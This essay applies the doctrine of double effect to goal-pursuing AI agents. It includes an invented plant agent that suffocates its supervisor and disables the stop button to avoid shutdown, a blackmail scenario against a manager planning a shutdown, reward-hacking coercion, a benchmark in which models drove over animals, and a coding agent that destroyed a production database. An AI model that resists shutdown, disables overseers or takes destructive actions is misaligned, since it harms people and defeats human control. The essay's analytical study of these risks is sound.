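# Harm as a means and harm as a side effect when AI agents pursue goals

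## Double effect, and AI agents that pursue goals

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions of its own in order to reach a goal. It can harm people along the way, and the harm can stand in two different relations to the goal. Sometimes the harm helps: an agent disables an overseer who might have stopped it, and gets further because the overseer is out of action. That is harm as a means. Sometimes the harm does nothing for the goal, as when an agent runs a factory and the factory's waste poisons a river. That is harm as a side effect, whether or not the agent predicted it. (Harm as an end, which somebody wants for its own sake, is a further possibility. Writers on AI risk mostly set it aside, because they worry about indifference more than malice.)

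Moral philosophers discuss this difference through the principle of double effect. Under this principle, one may sometimes cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. A harm is "foreseen" if the person predicted it when acting, whether or not they aimed at it.

### Aquinas and the four conditions

Discussions of double effect usually start with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and the question of whether someone may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not. Aquinas disagreed in an article of his *Summa Theologica* headed *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*. He argued that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, not to kill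 the attacker. For Aquinas, the intention determines what kind of act it is, so this act counts as preserving a life, which is natural and lawful.

Aquinas set limits on killing in self-defence. The force has to be in proportion to the end, so a man who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully even if he meant well. A private person also may not intend the attacker's death, even to save himself. Only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may do that, and even they sin if they act from a private grudge. In the next article, on accidental killing, Aquinas says that someone who kills without meaning to is still guilty if he was doing something unlawful at the time, or something lawful without "due diligence", in the modern English of *Homicide*.

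Whether this amounts to the principle that later philosophers discuss is a matter of dispute. Černý reports that not all scholars take the passage as its first statement, and that they disagree over what Aquinas meant by an effect "outside the intention". Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, argued that this way of reasoning changed in character between Aquinas and the manuals of moral theology that came after him. The standard modern form owes more to those later writers. PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the Jesuit Jean Pierre Gury and to a 1949 paper by another Jesuit, Joseph Mangan. On Mangan's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if all of the following hold:

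1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for letting the bad effect happen.

Conditions 2 and 3 together distinguish means from side effects. Condition 2 concerns what the person is aiming at, while condition 3 concerns the order of causes. They normally fail together, because anyone who needs the bad effect to get the good one will usually aim at it. But a man might use no more force than his defence requires while also hoping to kill his attacker, an old enemy. He meets condition 3, because his escape does not depend on the death, but he fails condition 2, because he wants the death for its own sake.

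The principle of double effect does not work like an algorithm. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, Mangan called it a guide to prudent judgment and denied that it was a mathematical formula.

### The two bombers

Most people now learn the principle from an example about two wartime pilots. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave the example its popular form, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and on similar cases from Jonathan Bennett.

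A terror bomber bombs civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber bombs a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live nearby. Even if the two raids kill the same number of people and both pilots are equally certain of the deaths, many people judge that the terror bomber's raid is forbidden and that the tactical bomber's might be permissible.

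The deaths play a different causal role in each plan. In the terror bomber's plan, the bombs kill civilians, the deaths spread fear, and the fear weakens the enemy, so the deaths are a means to his goal. In the tactical bomber's plan, the bombs destroy the factory, and the loss of the factory weakens the enemy. The same explosions kill civilians, but his plan does not depend on their deaths.

In the traditional Catholic version of double effect, killing an innocent person as a means is always wrong. On a weaker, secular version, a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means. A terror bombing could then be right if enough were at stake, but it would need a stronger justification than a bombing that caused the same harm as a side effect.

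Even the tactical bomber has duties that the example leaves out. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a foreseen side effect must try to reduce it, even if that means accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. A pilot might have to fly lower, where he can aim better but guns can reach him, or wait until fewer people are near the factory. International humanitarian law has similar rules. Armed forces must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly complains that philosophers who use the tactical bomber example never mention a duty to warn anyone.

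### Using the distinction without the verdicts

Careful defenders of double effect don't think a harm is permissible just because it was unintended. Lack of intent is only one of several conditions. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones may intend only pain relief, but what he does is still indefensible, because the benefit is far too small to justify the death and there were other ways to relieve the pain. People do abuse the principle by treating lack of intent as enough. *Double Think and Double Effect* recounts that when Anscombe asked how Catholics had reconciled themselves so easily to modern war, her answer was "double think about double effect".

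Harming someone as a means is not always wrong. Hardly anyone objects when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life, even though the surgeon causes a serious injury as the means to that end. The same is true when a dentist prods a tooth and asks where it hurts, using the pain to find the damage.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the distinction has any moral weight. Some hold that only consequences count, which would make the two bombers' acts morally equivalent. Others accept that intentions matter but doubt that they determine which acts are permissible. On their view, which the entry attributes to T. M. Scanlon among others, a person's intention bears on what was wrong with their reasoning.

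We may also be unable to apply the distinction neutrally. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in studies published in 2003 and 2006 that people are more likely to describe a result as intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. Many will be tempted to say that he meant to kill the workman. They will be less tempted to say so if he diverted it to save five people, although in both cases the workman's death does nothing to help him achieve his goal. If our moral reactions influence our descriptions in this way, the descriptions cannot be independent evidence for those reactions.

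These are good reasons to keep the distinction for AI agents and leave the verdicts open. Whether a harm serves an agent's goal depends on the agent's plan, and one can try to work that out before deciding how bad the harm was or who is responsible for it. Scanlon's point makes the question more interesting for AI agents, because anyone who wants to predict what a system will do next has good reason to care how it made its last choice, whatever they think about permissibility.

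### Goals, and goals that serve other goals

Discussing an AI agent's means requires an account of what it is for the agent to have an end. The literature uses a thin notion. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any way of building the system, including neural networks and theorem provers, and it does not require the system to feel anything. An agent has a goal in this sense when it selects its actions for their tendency to bring something about.

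In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. Final goals could be almost anything. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on a particular island and calculating the decimals of pi.

Instrumental goals are easier to guess than final goals, because many final goals call for the same ones. *Instrumental Convergence*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a comparison with drivers, who are headed for many different places but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point.

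Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that has been given no instructions about its own survival. A robot that is switched off plays no chess. So if the robot can predict the effects of being switched off, and picks whichever action leads to the most good chess, it will act to keep itself running, even if it has no fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could understand and explain the argument, but very smart people still disputed it.

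The same argument applies to resources. More space, time, matter and energy can help an agent achieve nearly any goal. Even a modest goal may not limit how much the agent can use. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Afterwards, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking doesn't require the agent to give up anything it values, it has no reason to stop.

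Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. The intermediate goals he listed were survival, acquiring resources, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, and developing better technology.

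The thesis has qualifications that people tend to forget. It applies to goals that extend some way into the future, since an agent with nothing left to do has no reason to preserve itself. The pursuit of the goal has to continue, but if the agent is software, no particular copy has to survive. An agent that can't easily gather or use resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. Rivals complicate the reasoning in ways that Bostrom admitted nobody fully understood. The thesis is also not enough to predict an agent's specific actions.

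In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill in tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

These arguments are about what would help a capable planner. Evidence about how existing systems behave has to come from experiments and incidents. But the arguments do explain why harm can arise even when the goal is innocent. If staying switched on helps an agent reach its goal, a person who can switch it off is an obstacle. Bostrom concluded that an agent whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself. Omohundro said that such a system would have no built-in concern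 about whom it hurt in acquiring resources.

### A plant, its supervisor and its neighbours

We can put numbers on the distinction with an invented example. An AI agent runs an industrial plant, and its only goal is the plant's earnings. The plant earns 100 on a day when it runs and nothing otherwise. A human supervisor has a stop button, and each day there is a 0.2 probability that the supervisor will press it and halt the plant. If the agent doesn't interfere, the plant's expected earnings are 0.8 × 100 = 80 a day.

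The agent also controls the ventilation. It can cut the air to the control room, which reduces its earnings by 5, so that the supervisor faints and cannot press the button. The plant is then certain to run, and the agent's expected earnings are 100 − 5 = 95. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected earnings cuts the air. Nobody told it to dislike the supervisor or to value keeping the plant running for its own sake. Keeping the plant running is an instrumental goal, and making the supervisor faint is a means to it.

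The plant can also burn a cheaper fuel, which adds 10 to the expected earnings whether or not the agent cuts the air. Smoke from this fuel makes the people who live next door ill. The agent's model of the world predicts the illness as reliably as it predicts the fainting, so the agent foresees both harms when it burns the cheaper fuel.

The fainting is harm as a means, like the deaths in the terror bomber's plan. The agent's action causes the fainting, which removes the risk of a halt and so adds to the agent's earnings. The neighbours' illness is harm as a side effect, because the extra 10 comes from the price of the fuel and not from the illness.

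If a human manager had chosen the two actions, cutting the air would fail Mangan's conditions because the bad effect produces the good one. Burning the cheap fuel passes that test, but the manager would also need a grave enough reason to make the neighbours ill, and the gain is 10 a day. Walzer would also ask whether the manager had considered a filter or paying for the better fuel. On any plausible reading, burning the cheap fuel fails too. The agent's calculation includes only earnings, so it takes both actions and expects 105.

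One might object that the agent doesn't strictly need the supervisor to faint. It only needs the button to stay unpressed, and a supervisor who had fallen asleep would work just as well. This objection raises what philosophers call the closeness problem, which is the difficulty of saying whether a harm closely tied to the means is part of the means.

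## Harm as a means

If we set aside the closeness problem, we can say, as most people would, that making the supervisor faint was the agent's means of keeping the plant running. The agent made the supervisor faint because that helped it reach its goal, and most of the difficulty in defining harm as a means is in saying what "because" means here.

A harm can be a means even if it doesn't help. If an electrician had disconnected the stop button a week earlier, the agent would gain nothing by cutting the air, but it would still have cut it to make the supervisor faint. A harm can also help without being a means. Suppose the smoke from the cheap fuel drives away a neighbour who was about to sue the plant's owners. The agent benefits from the neighbour's illness, but if its model of the world didn't include a lawsuit, it can't have chosen the fuel to prevent one, so the illness is still a side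 effect.

Wanting a harm and then causing it does not make the harm intentional. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, and they retell an old philosophers' example about a man called Louis. He sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis caused the death he was hoping for, but he did not run the man over in order to kill his uncle, because he didn't know who the man was.

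Reaching a goal can take a chain of steps, and each step is a means to it. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that, like Omohundro's chess robot, resists being switched off. On their account, it intends to resist just as much as it intends to get beans and operate the espresso machine. Resisting may hurt nobody if locking a door is enough. But if the robot breaks someone's wrist to keep them away from the switch, the injury is harm as a means to making coffee.

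An agent can also use a harm that it merely lets happen. Jeff McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines a passer-by who finds an accident victim and could save him with first aid, but notices his organ donor's card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she calls an ambulance instead, knowing that he will live just long enough for surgeons to take his organs. She never touches him, but she leaves his injuries untreated because that helps her friends. A different passer-by, who withholds first aid only because she is afraid of catching something from his blood, gains nothing from his injuries.

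### Harm as an end

McMahan remarks that hardly anyone defends causing harm for its own sake, except perhaps to people who deserve it, so arguments about double effect are mostly about means and side effects.

Harm as an end and harm as a means can look alike until the harm stops being useful. If the plant's supervisor resigned and moved abroad, the agent would have no further reason to hurt them, whereas somebody who hated the supervisor might follow them abroad to do it. The amount of harm can also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reading of Aquinas on self-defence in which a man who lets killing guide his efforts will fight more viciously than he needs to in order to stay alive.

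So harm as a means has a limit that harm as an end lacks. But the agent has no reason to stay near that limit unless extra harm reduces its earnings. If shutting off the air completely were slightly cheaper than thinning it, the agent would shut it off, even though this would kill the supervisor instead of making them faint. A person who uses harm as a means may behave differently. McMahan's later paper *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018) describes someone who kills one innocent person to save many others and makes a substantial sacrifice so that the death is painless. The killer treats the victim as a means, but not merely as a means, a distinction McMahan takes from Derek Parfit. An agent whose only goal is earnings would have no reason to give up any of them to make the death painless.

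### Removing people and using them

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of double effect on the ground that some harmful choices involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. He distinguished two ways a harm can serve a goal. Eliminative agency, in words that McMahan quotes, "aims to remove an obstacle or difficulty that the victim presents", and opportunistic agency "benefits from the presence of the victim". McMahan calls the opportunistic kind "exploitative".

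Eliminative and opportunistic harm can be told apart by asking how the agent would fare if the victim had never been there. The plant agent expects 100 a day with no supervisor, 95 with an unconscious one and 80 with one who is awake. It would do best if the supervisor had never existed, so the harm is eliminative. In a case of Thomas Nagel's, you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends are badly hurt. The only car nearby belongs to an old woman who is frightened of you and has locked herself in the bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her small grandchild's arm. Without the child you would lose your means of persuading her, so this harm is opportunistic, as is shoving a soldier onto a grenade to shield everybody else.

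An AI agent that disables an overseer does eliminative harm, whether it drugs them, locks them in or has them arrested. The overseer's ability to intervene is enough to make them an obstacle.

Blackmail can combine removing an obstacle with using a person. An agent that handles a company's email might learn that a manager plans to shut it down on Friday and has been hiding gambling debts. It threatens to expose him unless he cancels the shutdown. The manager is an obstacle, and the agent would be better off if nobody had ever held his job. But the threat works only if he is there, is afraid, and still has the authority to cancel, so the agent removes the obstacle by using him. If it instead blackmailed a system administrator who had no part in the decision but knew a useful password, the harm would be purely opportunistic.

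The threat is a means because the manager's fear helps the agent. Once he has refused, carrying out the threat by exposing his debts may not help, unless it discredits him before Friday or makes the next threat easier to believe.

Writers on AI risk also worry about agents that treat people's bodies or land as material. An agent that took bodies for their matter or energy would do opportunistic harm, since it would have less material if the people had never existed. Taking land is harder to classify, because the agent needs the ground but has no use for the people on it. In a case of McMahan's, you are running from a murderer, and the only way out is a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker on it. If you shake the bridge to tip her off, you kill her eliminatively. If you run across, foreseeing that she will probably fall but ready to jump over her if she hangs on, you kill her as a side effect.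 Similarly, an agent that drives people off a plain to build on it does eliminative harm, while one that builds around them until heat and fumes make the place unliveable may be doing harm as a side effect. Some philosophers would resist calling even the first agent's harm purely eliminative, because people have a claim to the place where they are standing, and whoever clears them off it takes advantage of something that is theirs.

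Quinn suggested that it would be unsurprising if we found opportunistic harm harder to justify than eliminative harm. McMahan finds this plausible but insists that eliminative killing still treats the victim as a means, and other philosophers doubt that there is any general moral difference. Forecasting an agent's behaviour doesn't require settling this dispute. The more important difference for a forecast is that eliminative harm gives an agent reason to want the victim gone, while opportunistic harm gives it reason to want the victim within reach.

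### How an aim guides action

Up to now the difference between a means and a side effect has been a difference in how an outcome fits into a plan. There is an argument that it should also show in what the agent does:

1. An agent that adopts a harm as a means has a plan that works only if the harm happens.
2. Such an agent looks for ways to bring the harm about, avoids options that would prevent it, and checks whether it has happened.
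3. A harm that the agent merely foresees plays no such part, because the plan works just as well without it.
4. So if circumstances change and the harm no longer follows from what the agent is doing, an agent that needs the harm will do something else to bring it about. An agent that merely foresaw the harm will carry on as before.

Premise 1 is nearly a definition, although it holds only for the agent's current plan. Premise 2 rests on an account of intention that Michael Bratman, the philosopher behind the popular version of the two bombers, gave in 1987. Bratman held that an intention has three marks: it prompts reasoning about how to achieve the thing intended, rules out conflicting plans, and leads the agent to track success and adjust.

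A terror bomber has to find out when the streets will be full, and he can't agree to evacuate the city the night before. If he learns afterwards that everyone was in the shelters, he has failed and has reason to send the planes back. A tactical bomber doesn't need to know where the civilians are, except to avoid them. He can accept an evacuation, and if the factory is destroyed and everyone survives, his raid has gone better than he expected.

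The best source for premise 3 is Nagel's lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*, which includes the arm-twisting case and is available online from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). Nagel asked how aiming at a result differs from knowingly producing it, and answered that a goal guides the action that aims at it. Someone who aims at a result, whether as a means or an end, has to be ready to adjust when circumstances get in the way. If you twist a child's arm to make the child cry out and the child doesn't, you have to twist harder. An effect that you merely foresee doesn't guide your action in this way.

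Nagel wanted to explain why it seems so much morally worse to do harm as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and he developed the idea in *The View from Nowhere*. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) summarises the later version as the claim that aiming at evil, even as a means, lets evil guide what one does and so pushes directly against the force that evil ought to have on us. The handout reasonably adds that this may explain why people recoil from such acts without establishing that nobody should perform them.

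The prediction in step 4 depends only on the claim about guidance, not on the moral conclusion. The claim about guidance applies to good means as well as bad ones. An agent that needed the supervisor's signature every morning would have the same kind of reason for keeping the supervisor healthy as the plant agent has for making the supervisor faint.

### Trying again

In the plant example, an unconscious supervisor is worth 20 a day to the agent, because the risk of a halt costs it that much, and cutting the air costs 5. If the supervisor opens a window and stays awake, the agent can restore the air and expect 80 again, or it can spend another 8 to jam the window shut and expect 100 − 5 − 8 = 87, so it jams the window. If the supervisor finds another way to breathe, the agent will look for another way to stop them, and will continue until the total cost reaches 20 a day.

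The neighbours also protect themselves by buying air filters, and they recover. The agent's earnings don't change, so it has no reason to spend anything on defeating the filters.

McMahan describes two cases with the same structure, in which someone sends a rich uncle out into a storm to roll up the car windows and lightning kills him. In one, the sender just wants the windows closed and ignores a one-in-a-million risk. In the other, the sender wants the inheritance and thinks such a safe attempt is worth making. McMahan is interested in the moral difference, but the senders would also differ in what they had reason to do next if the uncle had come back unhurt. The first would have no reason to send him out again, while the second would have reason to think of another errand.

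An agent that needs a harm may also make a back-up plan in case the harm doesn't happen. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) imagine that Jack persuades Sam to drive to a coffeehouse so that Jack can be alone with Mary. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. Bill, meanwhile, believes that he can't carry out his criminal plans unless Sam dies. He expects the drunk drivers to kill Sam, but he drives to the car park anyway, to kill Sam himself if they don't. Fischer and colleagues use the pair as an objection to Quinn's answer to the closeness problem, but it also shows how a back-up plan can reveal that an agent needs the harm. Jack has no use for one, because his plan works with Sam alive at the coffeehouse.

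The same reasoning covers people who protect the victim. The plant agent would lose 20 a day if a colleague came to air the control room, so it has reason to keep the colleague out, even though the colleague has never touched the stop button. Similarly, if a doctor runs up to the accident with a first-aid kit, the passer-by who was afraid of infection will be relieved, but the one who wants the organs has reason to send the doctor away.

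How a victim can escape depends on whether the agent needs them gone or present. A supervisor who resigns and hands over the button is no longer in the agent's way, so the agent has no reason to go after them, though it may turn to whoever has the button next. But a supervisor who runs out of the building with a remote control is still in the way. When the harm is opportunistic, the agent is using the victim, so running away is more likely to make the agent chase them. How far it pursues them will depend on how easily it can find somebody or something else to use.

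### Where the prediction fails

Suppose the plant closes for good tonight, so the agent needs the supervisor out of action for only one day. Suppose also that the agent can cut the wire to the stop button at a loss of 1. When the supervisor opens the window, the agent can jam the window and expect 87, or restore the air, cut the wire and expect 99. It therefore restores the air and cuts the wire, and the supervisor spends the day awake and unhurt, with a stop button that doesn't work. From tomorrow the agent has no reason to do anything to them.

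Here the agent does not attempt the harm again, although the harm was its means an hour earlier. Instead, it tries another way to make the plant unstoppable, which was the purpose of the harm. Step 4 of the argument is therefore too strong. An agent returns to the harm only if the harm is still the best route it can find. Once it finds a better one, premise 1 is not true of its new plan. The new route might be harmless, like the wire, or it might hurt someone else.

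How long the agent needs the harm to last also matters. In one of McMahan's self-defence cases, someone turns a flame-thrower on an attacker and may intend only to incapacitate him. In another, the same person has attacked several times, and the defender intends to kill him to prevent further attacks. A defender who needs an attacker out of action only briefly can then walk away, but one who needs him out of action permanently has a reason to come back if he survives.

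The prediction fails in a different way when an agent is too weak to replan. A crude program might cut the air because a search through possible actions once ranked that best, and never check whether the supervisor has fainted. The harm was a means when the search chose the action, because the fainting made the action score well. But when the window opens, the program doesn't respond. It goes on paying 5 a day for a ventilation setting that achieves nothing, and an observer might conclude that the supervisor's discomfort had been a side effect of the ventilation schedule. Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, one based on an agent's own model and the other on its behaviour. They show that the two definitions agree if the agent adapts only in order to gain and is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it would find the best response however its circumstances changed. Without the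 assumption of robust optimality, a failure to adapt is poor evidence that a harm was a side effect.

One could defend Nagel's argument by saying that the crude program never aimed at the fainting, because aiming requires a readiness to adjust, but this makes the argument nearly true by definition. It is more useful to accept that a weak agent can do harm as a means without any persistence, and that the same agent may well become persistent when its developers make it better at planning.

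Harm that would be a side effect for a stronger agent can become a means for a weaker one. McMahan describes a victim who is about to be murdered while an innocent person stands nearby. In one version, the innocent person is behind the murderer, and the victim's powerful gun sends a bullet through both of them, killing the bystander as a side effect. In another, she is in front of the murderer and the gun is too weak to shoot through her, so the victim must first shoot her to get her out of the way. Similarly, a less capable AI agent may have to remove people whom a more capable one could work around.

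The last difficulty is a side effect that the agent has to keep causing. The neighbours, tired of buying filters, climb up at night and block the plant's chimney. The plant can't burn the cheap fuel without a chimney, so the agent has it cleared, and the neighbours fall ill again. When they block it again, the agent has it cleared and puts up a fence. The illness still contributes nothing to the agent's earnings, even though it comes back every time somebody stops it and the agent acts against the people trying to protect the victims, as the argument led us to expect when a harm is a means. The agent is defending its use of the fuel, which is worth 10 a day to it, and will spend up to that much to do so. If the neighbours get the council to ban the fuel, they can expect the agent to work against the council. If they fit a filter that traps the smoke and leaves the chimney clear, the agent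 has no reason to interfere.

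## Harm as a side effect

The plant agent foresaw that its smoke would make the neighbours ill, and it burned the cheap fuel anyway. In many other cases, the agent doesn't predict the side effect. A side effect is overlooked if the agent didn't predict it but had the information to do so, or could easily have got it. It is unforeseeable if the agent couldn't have predicted it from anything it knew or could reasonably have checked.

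The neighbours could fall ill in any of these ways. The agent might have a medical report on the fuel in its files and never open it, or the supplier might have mixed in a new chemical without telling anyone. In each case the illness would be equally bad and would contribute equally little to the plant's earnings. The cases differ in how the agent might respond to new information. An agent that had overlooked the illness might stop burning the fuel once somebody showed it the report, but only if its goal gave it a reason to stop. The plant agent's only goal is earnings, so it would read the report and keep burning the fuel.

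### Indifference

If two actions earn the same amount, the plant agent ranks them equally even when one makes the whole street ill. If the harmful action earns slightly more, the agent takes it.

Suppose the agent's goal subtracted an amount *w* for each neighbour who fell ill, and that burning the fuel made four people ill and earned an extra 10. The agent would then burn the fuel only if 4*w* were less than 10, so *w* would have to be below 2.5. An indifferent agent has a *w* of zero, so it would burn the fuel for any gain. Even a very small *w* can change what the agent does. If somebody offered to fit a free filter to the chimney, an agent with a *w* of 0.1 would accept, while an indifferent agent would have no reason to accept or refuse.

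The phrase "negative side effects" entered AI safety largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, which put the problem first in a list of five research problems. Others had already informally discussed a version of it as the problem of building "low impact agents". The 2016 paper gives the example of an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. Amodei and colleagues write that a goal covering only one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects".

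Amodei and colleagues argued that the changes made by an indifferent agent will be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make something worse than better. This is plausible for offices and towns, though a particular change could still be good. Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

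"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" next discusses reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess with something it can't see through. Amodei and colleagues warned that if a human supplies the reward, the agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get it, which would be harm as a means. They were sorting problems by how a designer comes to write a bad goal and weren't concerned with double effect, but they still put the most obvious case of harm as a means under a different heading from the robot that knocks over a vase as a side effect.

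### Driving over animals

Experiments can measure how far real systems resemble the plant agent. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a simulated farm to work on. Each model controlled two tractors that carried corn to a barn across a pasture full of animals, hay bales and rocks. An autopilot steered, and when something blocked the route, it stopped, named the obstacle and let the model choose whether to drive over it, swerve around it or leave the pasture. Swerving usually used 2 units of fuel, and leaving the pasture used a good deal more. Hitting a rock used 10 units and damaged the tractor, but driving over a pig did neither. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything.

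The models almost never hit rocks (the worst did so 1% of the time), so they understood the controls and the prices. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that every animal death was a choice, not an accident. That is mostly fair, since the model had just read the animal's name and an offer to "drive over it". The only three animals that GPT-5.6 Terra killed may be exceptions. All were boars, and the model's messages described a boar as harmless or safe to pass, which was not in the instructions.

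In the main version of the game, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that their team would be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality", which they left undefined. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over the animal in 0.4% of encounters (3 of 712), and GPT-4o mini in 98.8% (162 of 164). Five of the six reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, stayed below 6%. When the researchers removed morality from the instructions, all six reasoning models drove over more than 84% of the animals, and three of them drove over every one. Since about 22% of the detours in the game used no extra fuel, those three must have killed animals that they could have spared without using more fuel.

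When the animals weren't part of the goal, most models treated them like the hay bales, as indifference predicts. Without the morality criterion, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and drove over the pig. The results under the morality criterion are harder to interpret, because the models tended to start from the criterion when reasoning about how to treat the animals. A model that spares a pig because a moral agent would, and because somebody is scoring its morality, may be sparing the pig as a means to a better score. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 outright that the treatment of animals would count, both killed fewer than 1%. The transcripts can't show whether any of this moral reasoning is sincere.

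The researchers also varied how much fuel a detour used, which comes close to measuring *w*. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals when a detour used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7% when it used 8. GPT-5.6 Terra killed more as detours used more fuel, but still spared about 95% at the highest amount. Across the whole range, four of the six models tested responded to the amount of fuel by more than chance would explain.

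An agent can also have a fact in front of it and give it little weight. When Brazilek and colleagues switched off Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning but kept the morality criterion, its kill rate rose from 4.5% to 94.3%, though the text about the pig was the same. GPT-5 mini's rose from 5.4% to 60.9%. In a similar result, the morality criterion made no significant difference to how much corn the models stole from a neighbour's field, though the game clearly labelled the field as the neighbour's. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game prompted the models about each animal but not about the theft. Both results blur the line between foreseen and overlooked harm, because an agent can have all the information it needs and not use it in its decision.

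The middle of the ranking depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, which included four bullet points on driving that were left over from an earlier design and never mentioned animals. Removing them cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's kill rate from 38.7% to about 4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.8% to about 3%. The extremes of the ranking and the effect of the morality criterion held after this change, so those findings are safer. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues think the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, but admit that the models may have seen some wild animals as pests. They also left two models out of the results, including Claude Opus 5, which gave no answer in over a quarter of its encounters because of a content filter. Because the test is a game, its results don't show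 how the same models would drive a real tractor.

One could also question whether these deaths are side effects. The tractor only needs the square where the pig is standing, and the harvest would go just as well if the pig wandered off. But in the game a tractor can't share a square and flattens whatever it drives onto, so flattening the pig is arguably how the tractor gets through. This is a mild form of the closeness problem, and Brazilek and colleagues reasonably follow ordinary usage in calling the deaths side effects.

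### Two deleted databases

Some of the clearest examples of overlooked harm come from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. In alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes an incident on 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He was also using Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from the setup that already ran an online course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

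The state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed yet and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform files across and pointed the agent to them so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then said that Terraform's destroy command would be a cleaner way to delete the duplicates. This sounded sensible to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, with two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and all the automatic backups he could see. Amazon found a surviving copy of the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, and restored it about 24 hours later.

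The agent's task was to remove the duplicates, and it would have succeeded just as well if the live database had survived, so destroying the database was a side effect. The agent seems to have overlooked this risk, although it had unpacked the old state file itself and Terraform can list its planned changes before making them. Grigorev's account records what the agent announced and did, not what it predicted, but nothing in it suggests that the agent expected to delete the platform.

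Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run such commands without checking them. Nolan (2026), in the *Fortune* report *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, likewise traces the loss to a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop and to the safety checks he gave up by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes.

An agent's indifference can contribute even to harm that nobody predicted, because it affects how hard the agent looks for possible harm. Suppose checking a command lowers an agent's score by 1 point, and there is a 1% chance the command will destroy something worth 1,000 points to the user. An agent that counts the user's loss as its own expects to lose 10 points by not checking, so it checks. An agent whose goal includes only the task skips the check to avoid losing the point, and if the command did destroy something, the agent could truthfully report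 that it hadn't known this would happen.

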